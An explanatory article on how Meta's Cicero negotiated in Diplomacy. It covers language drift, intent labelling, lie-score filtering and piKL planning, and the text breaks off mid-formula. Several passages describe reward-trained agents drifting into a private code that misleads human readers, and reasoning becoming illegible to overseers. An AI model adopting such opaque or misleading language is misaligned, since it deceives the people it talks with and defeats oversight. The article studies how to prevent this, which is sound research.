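# How Meta's Cicero negotiated in Diplomacy without training its words for reward

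## Diplomacy, and why training for victory can spoil an agent's language

Cicero is a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in free-form English. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced it in November 2022, after Cicero had finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a design that splits negotiation between a planner and a language model. The planner works out what Cicero should do on the board and what it should try to get the other player to do. The language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word and writes by drawing from those probabilities, puts the plan into a message. It learned only to predict what human players had written, and its training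 never rewarded it for winning.

That is an odd choice for a game that people win largely by talking, and the reasons for it begin with the rules.

### The game

Seven players represent Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units (armies or fleets). A player who gains centers may build more units at the end of the game year. Anyone who takes 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

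Each turn, the players first write to one another privately, in pairs. They can propose attacks, promise to stay out of a region or pass on what another player told them, but nothing they say is binding. Then all seven simultaneously submit one order for each of their units. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water.

Players in Diplomacy need to negotiate because a unit can support another player's unit. When two units contest a region, the side with more support normally wins, and equal support normally produces a standoff in which nobody moves. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress against a neighbour, but two players who agree on a plan can break a position that neither could break separately. Their orders have to match exactly. If England orders its fleet in the North Sea to support a French army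 moving from Belgium into Holland, and France sends that army somewhere else, the English order achieves nothing. Players' messages are full of plans this detailed, and a misunderstanding about a single region can ruin one.

Most games end with no player holding a majority. Cicero's league games stopped after the game year 1908, and the league then used sum-of-squares scoring. If player *i* holds *C*ᵢ centers, the score is

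score of *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (sum of *C*ⱼ² over all seven players).

Suppose the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers. The squares of these numbers add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%. The player with 5 centers has half as many as the leader but scores only a quarter as much, 25/238 or 10.5%. If a player wins outright, that player scores 100% and the others get nothing. Since the seven scores always add up to 100%, the average is 1/7, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any agent in the seven-player game.

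Researchers also study dialogue-free Diplomacy, in which players submit orders but cannot talk. They can still ally, though only by reading each other's moves.

### Two ways to train, and a measure of departure

In supervised learning, a program sees examples of the right output and adjusts its internal numbers to make those outputs more likely. For a language model trained on Diplomacy messages, the right output is whatever the human player wrote next. In reinforcement learning, the program acts without examples to copy, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more frequent. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the program plays with and against copies of itself.

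Either kind of training shapes a policy, a probability distribution over a player's possible actions in a turn. To say how far an agent's policy π has moved from a human policy τ, researchers generally use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

D(π ‖ τ) = sum over actions *a* of π(*a*) × ln[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

Divergence is measured in nats. If human players in some position support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack him 20% of the time, an agent that does the same has a divergence of zero. An agent that splits evenly has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats. One that attacks nine times in ten has about 1.15. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies changes the even split's divergence to 0.19. Putting the agent's policy first makes the divergence large when the agent does things people almost never do.

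### How reward loosens words from their meanings

Language drift is the loss of ordinary human meaning or form in an agent's language when that language is trained for task reward. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the usual setting. Researchers first train agents on human text so that they produce sensible sentences, then fine-tune them through interaction to raise a task score. Drift begins during fine-tuning.

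Two copies of a Diplomacy agent that practise together and earn points for centers can, through many accidents of training, develop a private code that works between them but misleads any human who reads it. For example, one copy might start to write "I will hold in Munich" when it is about to attack Burgundy, and the other might learn to respond with the right support. The attack succeeds and both collect the reward. The score doesn't favour the English meaning over the new one, so training doesn't correct the change. *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported this problem in a simple bargaining task, where updating both negotiating models led to divergence from human language.

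Rewarding agents for fluent English as well did not preserve meaning in the translation game of *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). The agents passed a sentence through an intermediate language, so the experimenters could check what had happened to the message along the way. Agents rewarded only for successful communication made flat, repetitive word choices. Adding a bonus for text that a language model rated as probable reduced the drift somewhat, but the agents overused common grammatical words and their sentences still did not keep their meaning. In Diplomacy, the failure that matters is a message in good English that does not say what its sender is going to do.

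Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, formalize the problem in a somewhat different setting, where a single model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They define drift as the expected KL divergence between human language and the model's output, with human language as the first argument. They prove that this reward training sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way as long as the answers stay correct. Supervised training does set a finite limit, because its examples come from a fixed distribution at a fixed distance from human language, and a model that keeps getting closer to those examples cannot move arbitrarily far from human language.

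Reward training allows drift but need not cause it, and in Sullivan and Koller's experiments it did not always do so. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, then had other language models guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. The third, which could already solve many of the problems before training, showed virtually no difference. So drift seems most likely when an agent has to discover new behaviour, as it presumably would when learning to out-negotiate people.

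### Why self-play works in chess and fails among people

Self-play has nevertheless produced the best-known successes in game-playing AI, in chess, Go and poker. It works in these games because, in their simplest form, they are two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, sound self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium, a policy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average whatever the opponent does, so the agent does not need to know how people play.

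The guarantee no longer holds when players need to cooperate. Suppose two allies can take a region if one attacks and the other supports. Either ally can take either role with the same result, so there are two equally good conventions. An agent that has learned one convention and plays with people who use the other will offer support that nobody uses and wait for support that never comes. Diplomacy contains a vast number of such choices, and people use only some of the workable combinations. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, remark that a self-play agent with a free communication channel and no human data would almost certainly not arrive at English.

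Several members of the Cicero team had already seen this happen in Diplomacy without dialogue. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, top human players practised against DORA and then played counted games. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. The team then trained DORA from scratch for the seven-player game. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11%, below the average of 14.3%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

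Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained DORA, which uses no human data, a second time from a different random starting point. They then put one copy from each run in games with six copies from the other. The lone agents scored about 3% and 8%. Although both runs had used the same method, they had apparently settled on conventions too different for the agents to work together. Sullivan and Koller found something similar in language. For the two models that drifted, separate reward-trained runs from the same starting model were less legible to one another than separate supervised runs were.

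DORA did less badly against people. In a dialogue-free tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran in 2022, with one agent and six humans in each game, it averaged 13% over 50 games, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. That is roughly an average score, but a poor one for a method that had beaten the best humans at the two-player game. Two agents that stayed close to human play averaged 26% and 27% in the same tournament. Starting self-play from a network trained on human games did not solve the problem either. Without a constraint to keep it close to human play, such an agent also moved away from it as training went on, much as a language model pretrained on English drifts when it is then trained for reward.

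### Two remedies

One remedy keeps the reward and charges the agent for leaving human behaviour. Instead of maximising expected reward alone, the agent maximises

expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where τ is a policy learned by imitating people and λ sets the price of each nat of departure. With λ at zero this is ordinary reward-seeking. With a very large λ the agent simply imitates. The other remedy never applies the reward to the words. A language model trained only on human text produces candidate sentences, and a separate procedure decides what they should be about or which of them to use.

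*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) uses agents that describe images to compare versions of two approaches: fine-tuning a captioning model on reward, and leaving the model untouched but re-ranking its captions. Fine-tuning on reward made the form of the model's sentences drift the most. A KL penalty limited the drift in both form and meaning. The re-ranking systems did best on the measure of meaning, though partly by construction, because the ranking used the captioning model's own probabilities. They also did well on the other measures.

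Both remedies have drawbacks. With a penalty, somebody has to choose λ, and a policy that stays near human play gives up any reward that lies further from it. Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the best possible policy in their setting puts all its probability on a single answer, which makes the divergence grow without limit even if the reasoning text never changes. The theorem does not establish how much skill is lost under a moderate penalty in practice, and they ran no experiment to measure it. If the words are not trained for reward, the language model cannot discover more persuasive phrasing than that of the people it imitates, and any strategic skill has to come from the procedure around it.

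Cicero uses the second remedy for its words and the first for its moves. Imitation alone was not good enough for the moves, because an agent that picks its actions purely by supervised learning from past dialogue is relatively weak and easy to exploit, according to Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022). Moves also take much less computation to practise than conversations. A program can compute the result of a set of orders exactly and estimate the value of the new position from the board, whereas simulating conversations throughout self-play would have required an enormous amount of computation, according to the Cicero paper. So the self-play had no dialogue and did not involve the language model, and it included a penalty for straying from human moves. Reward still affects what Cicero says, since the planner chooses the moves that a message expresses and one of the filters compares messages by their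 predicted effect on Cicero's score. But neither step changes what the language model has learned about how people use words.

Before any game, an intent model labelled each human training message with the actions it implied. Cicero's dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, learned from these labels to write messages that fit a given set of actions. During play, a message scheduler decides when to write and to whom. An imitation model uses the board and the conversation to make a first prediction of what the players will do, called the anchor policy. The planning algorithm, piKL, refines that prediction, using a value function to estimate what each resulting position is worth, and picks an action for Cicero. Cicero then selects an action to propose to the recipient, and the imitation intent model fills in likely moves for later turns. Together these actions form the intent.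 The dialogue model writes candidate messages to express the intent, which then pass through a nonsense filter and an intent-correspondence filter that checks for conflict with Cicero's own planned action. If the stakes differ enough between candidates, a value filter also drops those with the lowest predicted score. Cicero sends one of the remaining messages. It replans every time it sends or receives a message, and when the negotiation period ends it plays the last action it computed.

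## How the dialogue model learned to express a given plan

A language model trained on Diplomacy messages can write messages like those players write, but to be useful to a planner, it must also write about the particular orders it is given. Records of human games show what players wrote during a turn and which orders they submitted at the end of it, but not which plan each message expressed. Cicero's developers therefore had to estimate that plan for almost 13 million messages and add the estimates to the training data as labels.

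### The messages and the base model

For the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues started with data from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, a website where people play Diplomacy online. Of these games, 40,408 included dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in total, or about 319 per game. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the supplementary materials that they set aside 20,563 messages for checking the model and trained it on the rest.

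The website removed personal details before handing over the games, and the developers have withheld the messages to protect the players' privacy. Meta AI invited researchers to apply for access to data when it announced Cicero, but according to the supplement, the messages are available only to the paper's authors. Outsiders could get the code and request the trained models, according to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. But without the messages, they cannot repeat the labelling or compare the labels with the original conversations.

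The dialogue model began as R2C2, a Transformer (the kind of neural network behind most modern language models) with 2.7 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. R2C2 had already learned general English by restoring deliberately damaged passages of internet text. To adapt it to Diplomacy, Brown and colleagues added 109 tokens for the names of powers and regions and other common game text, and doubled its maximum input length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. They then trained it for 100,000 steps on 256 graphics processors.

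Even 2,048 tokens cannot hold a whole game. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, the team said that the models' input typically included only a few turns' worth of dialogue. An agreement from much earlier in the game can therefore affect the model's messages only through what has happened on the board since.

The input is one long piece of text. The table below lists its parts, with values from a sample training example in which Turkey writes to Austria in the fall of 1902. (To avoid printing real conversations, the developers had the model write the dialogue in this sample.)

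| Part of the input | What it contains | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue history | Messages between the sender and all six other players | Turkey has just asked Austria to confirm a plan |
| Draw votes | Players who have voted to end the game in a draw | None |
| Order history | Recent orders of all seven players | Orders for spring 1902 |
| Game state | Every player's units and centers, and any possible retreats | Turkey has two armies, two fleets and four centers |
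| Intent | Planned orders for sender and recipient | Nine orders for fall 1902, then a build and the orders for spring 1903 |
| Game settings | Anonymity, turn length, scoring, visibility of draw votes | Anonymous, 1,440 minutes per turn, sum-of-squares scoring, public draw votes |
| Player rating | The sender's strength, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Message details | Sender, turn, seconds since the last message | Turkey, fall 1902, 6,225 seconds |

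Everything in the table except the intent was already in the website's records or easy to compute from them.

### The loss, without and with a plan

Training consists of adjusting the model to lower a number called the loss. Without the intent, the loss for one training message is

loss = −[sum over *k* = 1 … |*y*| of ln *p*θ(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁)].

Here *x* is the input text, *y* is the message the human player wrote, |*y*| is its length in tokens, and *y*ₖ is its *k*-th token. The model's parameters are θ, and *p*θ is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the input and the message's earlier tokens. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the human's message.

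Adding the intent *z* changes only what the model reads before it predicts:

loss = −[sum over *k* = 1 … |*y*| of ln *p*θ(*y*ₖ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁)].

Suppose a player wrote "Support Munich", with one token per word. Without the plan in its input, a model might give "Support" a probability of 0.5 and then "Munich" 0.2, since several units could use support. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, or about 2.3. If the input includes a planned order to support Munich, a trained model might still give "Support" 0.5 but give "Munich" 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.9. Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the model to use the plan whenever the plan helps predict the message.

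Neither formula contains the game's score, so messages from players who lost count as much as messages from players who won. Adding the intent therefore brings no new risk of language drift.

Researchers had used the same technique, conditional generation with a control code, to set the style of generated dialogue. In principle, it works for any property that a program can extract from the training messages. After training, developers can set the property directly or, as in Cicero, have a planner set it. But the labels must match the messages closely, because the model will learn to ignore orders that don't help it predict the text.

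### What counts as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take, in the current turn and several later ones, if no further dialogue follows it. In practice, an intent runs through the next movement turn. A spring message comes with orders for that spring and the following fall, and a fall message comes with orders for that fall, any winter builds and orders for the next spring.

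An intent defined this way describes what the two players would do next, including with units that the message never mentions. It leaves out what the sender felt or hoped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study of Cicero's communication by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, instead annotated messages with abstract meaning representation, a notation that records the meaning of a sentence as a graph. An intent describes the language more crudely, but a planner that compares sets of orders can produce one directly.

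The definition includes the recipient's orders as well as the sender's, because many messages are requests and the sender's own orders would not show what the sender was asking for.

### Why not use the orders people played?

The orders that both players submitted at the end of the turn would often be wrong as labels, though they would be the easiest to use because the records already contain them.

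Some players lie about their plans. If Germany writes "I will hold in Munich" and then attacks Burgundy, labeling the message with the submitted orders would pair a promise to hold with an attack. A model trained on enough such pairs would learn that players who plan to attack Burgundy sometimes promise to hold. During play, it could then write a false promise even when given Cicero's true plan.

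Other senders mean what they write and later change their minds. Germany might propose a move to Burgundy, hear a better offer from England a minute later and go to Holland instead. Labeling the first message with Germany's submitted orders would then attach a plan that Germany formed only after sending it.

So the developers replaced the submitted orders with the intent model's prediction of what the players would do if the message were sincere and the conversation ended there.

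### How the labelling worked

The intent model learned from the same human games as the dialogue model. The dialogue model takes orders and writes a message, whereas the intent model takes the dialogue, board, recent orders and other game information and predicts the orders a player will submit. It writes them in the notation players use, in which "A APU H" means that the army in Apulia holds and "F ION TUN" means that the fleet in the Ionian Sea moves to Tunis. Brown and colleagues built it on a different base model, BART-large, which they first trained to predict Diplomacy messages and then retrained to predict actions.

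During this training, the model received a turn's dialogue and learned to predict the orders that followed. When the developers used it to label a message, they changed its input dialogue in three ways.

- They cut the history at the message, so later conversations could not affect the label.
- To predict the sender's orders, they showed the model only the messages that the sender had sent or received. To predict the recipient's orders, they showed only the conversation between the two players, as if the recipient were not coordinating with anyone else.
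- They added two invented messages, in which sender and recipient each told the other "I've entered those orders."

The invented messages matter most for requests. Suppose Italy asks Germany, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" Germany has not answered yet and might well refuse, so an ordinary prediction could give Germany some other move. The label would then omit the move Italy requested. When the invented messages make both players appear to confirm their orders, the model should predict the move to Burgundy.

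This departs somewhat from the definition of an intent, which is supposed to contain what the players would most likely do without further dialogue. The developers obtained the intent by adding further dialogue that always implied agreement, so the labels lean towards what a message proposes rather than what would probably have happened. This seems better for controlling a language model, because the dialogue model learns that when the recipient's orders in the intent include a move to Burgundy, the message often asks for that move. A planner can then get the model to request a move by putting it in the recipient's orders.

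### The lie score

Cutting the history deals with changes of plan but not with lies. An intent model trained on many broken promises might label "I will hold in Munich" with an attack because similar messages preceded attacks in its training data. Brown and colleagues wanted the labels to match what the messages said, so they removed from that data the turns in which somebody had probably lied.

Nobody had marked the lies in 40,408 games. The developers estimated them from what the victims would be likely to write afterwards. For a turn *t*, the lie score is

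*L*(*s*ₜ, *D*ₜ) = maximum over *i*, *j* of [sum over *m* in *M* of *P*ᵢ→ⱼ(*m* | *s*ₜ₊₁, *D*ₜ)].

For each pair of players, the developers added up the probabilities that player *i* would open the next turn by sending player *j* each accusation in a set *M*, such as "you lied to me last turn". They kept the highest total for any pair. The probability of accusation *m* is *P*ᵢ→ⱼ(*m* | *s*ₜ₊₁, *D*ₜ), where *D*ₜ is the dialogue of the turn and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the game state after everyone's orders took effect. The state when the turn began is *s*ₜ.

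If Germany promised France it would stay out of Burgundy and a German army is now there, a model that predicts human messages well should assign a fairly high probability to an angry message from France. If Germany kept the promise, the accusation would be out of place and get a very low probability. The score measures only how well the accusation would fit, whether or not France sent it in the real game.

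The probabilities came from an earlier dialogue model that Brown and colleagues had to train without intents, because the intents did not exist yet. The developers needed the lie scores to train the intent model, which they then needed to label the messages for the final dialogue model.

The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The 5% is a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie. The score misses lies that had no visible effect on the board, and it rises when a player breaks a promise by accident. Dropping the accidental cases does no harm, because a turn in which a player's messages don't match their orders is a bad training example whatever the reason.

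Direct labels of honesty exist on a much smaller scale. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 Diplomacy messages, about one for every 750 in Cicero's data. Senders recorded whether they meant to be truthful, and recipients recorded whether they believed them. Senders know their own intentions, so these labels should be more reliable than a score computed from imagined complaints, but nobody could collect them for games that had already finished. Detecting deception in the game is still a research problem, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) applies a form of reinforcement learning to it.

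The lie filter affected only the intent model's training. The trained intent model then labelled every message in the dialogue model's training data, including the lies. If the labelling worked as intended, a liar's "I will hold in Munich" was labelled "A MUN H", and the dialogue model learned to match a plan to hold with a promise to hold. The dialogue model could thus learn from dishonest players' wording without learning when they were dishonest.

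### How accurate the labels were

To test the labels, the developers wrote down by hand the orders mentioned in each of 194 messages. For Italy's question about Munich, they wrote "A MUN - BUR". They then counted how often the intent model's predicted orders contained these orders. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above it.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders |
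|---|---|
| Base model | 77% |
| + first trained to predict messages | 87% |
| + invented agreement messages | 93% |
| + turns with high lie scores removed | 97% |

The number of messages with errors fell from about 45 to about 6. The biggest gain came from training the model to predict messages before training it to predict orders, presumably because it then understood players' abbreviations and half-sentences better. The lie score accounts for the last 4 percentage points, or about 8 messages, but the size of that gain is quite uncertain with so few cases. The gains also depend on the order in which the developers added the steps, since a later step can only correct errors that earlier ones left.

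The test measures whether the label includes the orders that a message mentions, which matters most for the dialogue model. It doesn't measure whether the other orders in the label are plausible. It also provides little evidence about the labels for messages that mention no orders, such as greetings, complaints and gossip about a third player, although these were labeled with full sets of orders too.

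### One message from text to training example

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a short conversation about the attack on Holland, the earlier example of support. England asks France whether it wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France replies that Belgium is moving to Holland. England answers, "Alright i'll support you in".

This last message names no unit or region, so a search for place names would find nothing to label. The developers give the intent model the board and the conversation through England's answer, followed by the two invented confirmations. The model predicts orders for all of England's units, including "NTH S BEL - HOL", which means that the fleet in the North Sea supports the move from Belgium to Holland. It also predicts orders for all of France's units, including "BEL - HOL". These orders, continued through the next movement turn,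 become the label.

The training example for the dialogue model consists of the board, the conversation before England's answer and the label. The target is England's answer, word for word. The example leaves out the invented confirmations, which are no longer needed. To lower its loss, the model has to learn that a person with this plan might well write "Alright i'll support you in" after this exchange.

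England's opening question needs a different label. If the history stops there, France has not yet mentioned Holland, so the orders that fit are for the army in Belgium to hold and the fleet to support it in place. A label taken from the final orders would have paired the question with the attack on Holland, which England didn't yet know about.

During play, the orders come from the planner instead of the intent model. The published examples give England several different plans in the same position. When England plans to convoy an army to Belgium, it asks France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When it plans to help France take Belgium, it offers support instead.

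### Keeping the writing good during play

The website's messages came from both good and careless players. Intents determine which orders a message should fit but not which kind of player it sounds like, so the developers added controls that affect how Cicero writes.

The dialogue model takes a player rating as input, much as it takes an intent. Brown and colleagues computed Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from game results, as in chess, and divided players into five groups of roughly equal size. Each training message was labeled with its sender's group, so the model could learn how messages differ between groups. During play, Cicero always sets the group to 5, which contains roughly the top 20% of players. Because the ratings measure game results rather than writing, this improves Cicero's messages only to the extent that stronger players also write better ones.

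Cicero also uses nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 to limit which tokens the model can choose, because even tokens that make no sense in context get at least a tiny probability. At each step it ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, rescales them to add up to 100% and draws from that set. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, Cicero discards only the last. Without this limit, the chance of drawing an unlikely token grows with the length of the message. If the discarded tokens held 10% of the probability at every step, a model without the limit would draw at least one of them in 88% of 20-token messages.

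Cicero's opening messages varied most in quality, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, and at the start of a game there is no conversation. Diplomacy experts therefore wrote a set of good opening messages. Before Cicero writes its first message, the program picks two of these, addressed to other players, and inserts them into the dialogue history as though Cicero had already sent them. One expert message from Austria to Germany offers to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia free of troops and wishes Germany well. If the program inserts it before Austria writes to Italy, the model copies its friendly, specific manner, while the intent still determines the plan. In a blind comparison, people preferred the messages written with these prompts.

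The same tendency can make Cicero's messages worse later in a game, because one short or incoherent message makes others like it more likely. Good opening messages at least start the conversation in the right style.

### The richer intents that the team rejected

An intent contains the complete orders of two players, while most messages concern only a few of them. In one training example, Turkey's message begins "i want you to support me into the ION", meaning the Ionian Sea. That covers two of the intent's nine orders for the turn, the move by Turkey's fleet and the support from Austria's. Turkey then adds that it can't have Italy in the Aegean, although the intent contains no orders for Italy. The dialogue model imitated people in choosing which part of the plan to bring up and what reason to give for it.

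Bakhtin and colleagues considered giving the planner more control through richer intents that specified which orders to discuss, included third parties' actions or set a tone. They rejected these because richer intents are harder to label on human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to take the language model into situations unlike its training data.

The planner would have difficulty choosing a tone, for example, because Cicero's value function estimates scores from the board. It can compare an attack on Burgundy with a retreat, but it can't estimate whether a warm message is worth more than a curt one. Third-party actions would be harder to label, because the invented confirmations rely on both players being in the conversation. Each additional field also creates combinations that human players rarely or never produced, so a model that learned only by imitation would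 have few or no examples of them to draw on.

In *Strategic Games*, a recorded Stanford lecture, one of Cicero's developers said that intents would ideally cover long-term strategy, communication style and asking questions, but warned that a richer set of intents leaves more room for things to go wrong. The planner therefore had only loose control over Cicero's messages. In one published example, England plans to convoy an army to Norway and to move aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. England mentions both moves to Germany, but asks Russia only whether it minds an army in Norway. The model wrote Russia the same message, word for word, for a plan without the move to the Barents Sea.

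## How Cicero chose the plan behind each message

The dialogue model writes a message for any orders in its input, good or bad, so the strategy in Cicero's messages comes mostly from the planner. The actions in an intent should be good moves that also fit the conversation so far. The planner therefore has to use what other players say without treating all of it as true.

### Why imitation could not choose the moves

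The simplest planner would be a network that predicts what a person would do after a given conversation. Cicero includes such a network, which produces its anchor policy. Brown and colleagues show how a single message can distort its predictions. In their example, Cicero plays England, and the network gives a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, which follows naturally from its opening. Russia then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the network now gives a probability of 85% to a convoy to Belgium, which Russia would much prefer.

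According to the developers, people rarely thank each other for agreements they haven't made. In the training games, a message like this almost always came after a real agreement, and the player then usually made the move. The network learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement caused both. An opponent can exploit this by sending the thanks without an agreement. To resist, an agent needs some estimate of how much worse off the move to Belgium would leave it.

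### Trading expected score against human behaviour

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, the algorithm that supplies this estimate. It assumes that every player *i* wants to maximise

*u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

This is the same penalised objective as before, with the player's expected score *u*ᵢ as the reward, the anchor policy as τᵢ and everyone else's policies written as π₋ᵢ. If the expected score *Q*(*a*) of each action *a* is fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

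new π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp[*Q*(*a*)/λ].

In the earlier position, people support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack him 20% of the time. If the expected scores are 0.10 for supporting and 0.13 for attacking, then with λ = 0.01 the weights are 0.8 × exp(10) and 0.2 × exp(13). Dividing both by exp(10) leaves 0.8 and about 4.02, so the attack's probability is 4.02/4.82, or about 83%. With λ = 0.1, the weights reduce to 0.8 and about 0.27, and the attack's probability is about 25%. In general, a lead of λ in expected score multiplies an action's odds relative to another by *e*, or about 2.7. The attack's lead of 0.03 is three times the smaller λ but less than a third of the larger one.

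In a real position the expected scores are not fixed, because an attack is worth less if the neighbour is likely to defend against it. So piKL works in rounds. In round *t* it computes *Q* for every player against the current predictions for the others, applies the formula and averages the result into the prediction:

πᵗ = [(*t* − 1)/*t*] × πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/*t*) × new π.

If the attack becomes more likely in one round, the neighbour scores better by defending in the next, which lowers the value of the attack.

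The theory behind this procedure is weaker for Diplomacy than for two-player games. Jacob and colleagues proved that, averaged over many rounds and counting the penalty, a player using piKL does almost as well as it would have done with the best single policy in hindsight. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies also settle on one equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This stronger theorem doesn't cover Diplomacy, because the game has seven players and lets them cooperate.

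Jacob and colleagues got encouraging results in dialogue-free Diplomacy, however, when they put one piKL agent in games with six agents that only imitated people. With λ = 0.1, the piKL agent predicted human moves about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. A small penalty therefore made the agent both stronger and more humanlike, at least among opponents that play like people.

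### Why Cicero draws the penalty from a range

Some players are more calculating than others, so Cicero uses a variant called DiL-piKL, which draws a new λ for each player in each round instead of using one value for everyone. The six possible values run from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the last. A player with λ = 0.001 nearly always takes the action with the best expected score, while a player with λ = 0.3 does roughly what the anchor policy predicts. Because a player's λ is unknown, Cicero's prediction averages over all six values.

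In the example above, the six values of λ give attack probabilities from almost 100% down to 22%, with an average of about 62%. A single penalty of λ = 0.016 would also give 62%, but the results differ greatly when the attack is a mistake. Suppose attacking lowers the neighbour's expected score from 0.10 to zero. The probability of an attack is then about 0.05% with the single penalty but about 4% with the range, because players with the highest penalties still attack fairly often. People do blunder, so a good plan has to allow for it. Brown and colleagues chose a wide range to make Cicero's play robust against many kinds of opponent, including those who follow the conversation closely and those who depart from it.

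Cicero could instead have assumed that every other player acts like a network trained to imitate people, and then played the best response. Bakhtin and colleagues trained such an agent, BRBot, for Diplomacy without dialogue. It averaged 18% in games against a mixed pool of programs, while two agents that planned with several penalties averaged 28% and 29%. In the tournament against people, BRBot averaged 23%, 3 or 4 points less than those two agents, but the standard errors were 4 points, so that result alone doesn't show that it was weaker. BRBot was probably weaker because a network trained to imitate people makes gross mistakes more often than people do, and BRBot learned a strategy that depended on these mistakes.

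The developers adjusted the penalties in two further ways. They had noticed informally that players seem to care less about a given difference in score when a position is volatile. Cicero therefore simulates the position 100 times up to the next negotiation turn and raises λ when the estimated scores vary a lot. If their standard deviation is 0.10, for example, λ roughly doubles. On the game's first turn, Cicero also multiplies every λ by 10, so that it plays about as wide a variety of openings as people do and expects the same of others.

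### One planning cycle

A planning cycle begins with the anchor policy. Its network uses the board, the recent orders and the conversation to predict the orders that players will submit. The network resembles the intent model that labelled the training messages, but its input contains no invented agreement, because planning depends on what players will probably do rather than on what a message proposes.

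The planner cannot compare every possible action. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million possible actions. Cicero narrows these to 35 per player. It samples 30 actions from the anchor policy. It also samples up to 1,024 from a faster policy network, which was trained by reinforcement learning without dialogue, and keeps the 30 that this network rates most likely. From these 60 actions, Cicero keeps the 35 that the anchor policy rates most likely. The faster network can add strong moves that people often miss. But because the final selection depends on the anchor policy, an excellent move that hardly anyone would make after the conversation may be dropped before the planner estimates its value. Cicero also adds one action from the imitation intent model for itself and one for the recipient, so that at least one option fits the conversation.

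Next, Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, because conversations in the full game are private. If Cicero is Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, its prediction for France must not change, since France doesn't know about the message. In Diplomacy without dialogue, an agent can plan for all seven players at once, because everybody sees the same board.

For each pair, Cicero runs 256 rounds. In each round, it draws a penalty and an action for itself and for the other player, uses the faster policy network to choose actions for the remaining five players, works out the resulting board, and estimates both players' scores with the value function. It then updates both policies.

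These separate predictions miss any coordination among the other players. Suppose France will move to either the Ruhr or Munich, each with a probability of 50%, and Germany has privately agreed to support whichever move France makes. Taken separately, the predictions have Germany supporting the wrong move half the time. Cicero corrects this by sampling 1,000 combinations of actions and weighting each by

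probability under the joint policy / product of the players' separate probabilities.

The joint policy comes from the faster network, which predicts all players' orders together. If that network assigns a probability of 45% to each matching combination and 5% to each mismatch, the weights are 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 for a match and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for a mismatch. Matches then make up 90% of the weighted sample instead of half.

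Finally, Cicero chooses its own action, the one with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*),

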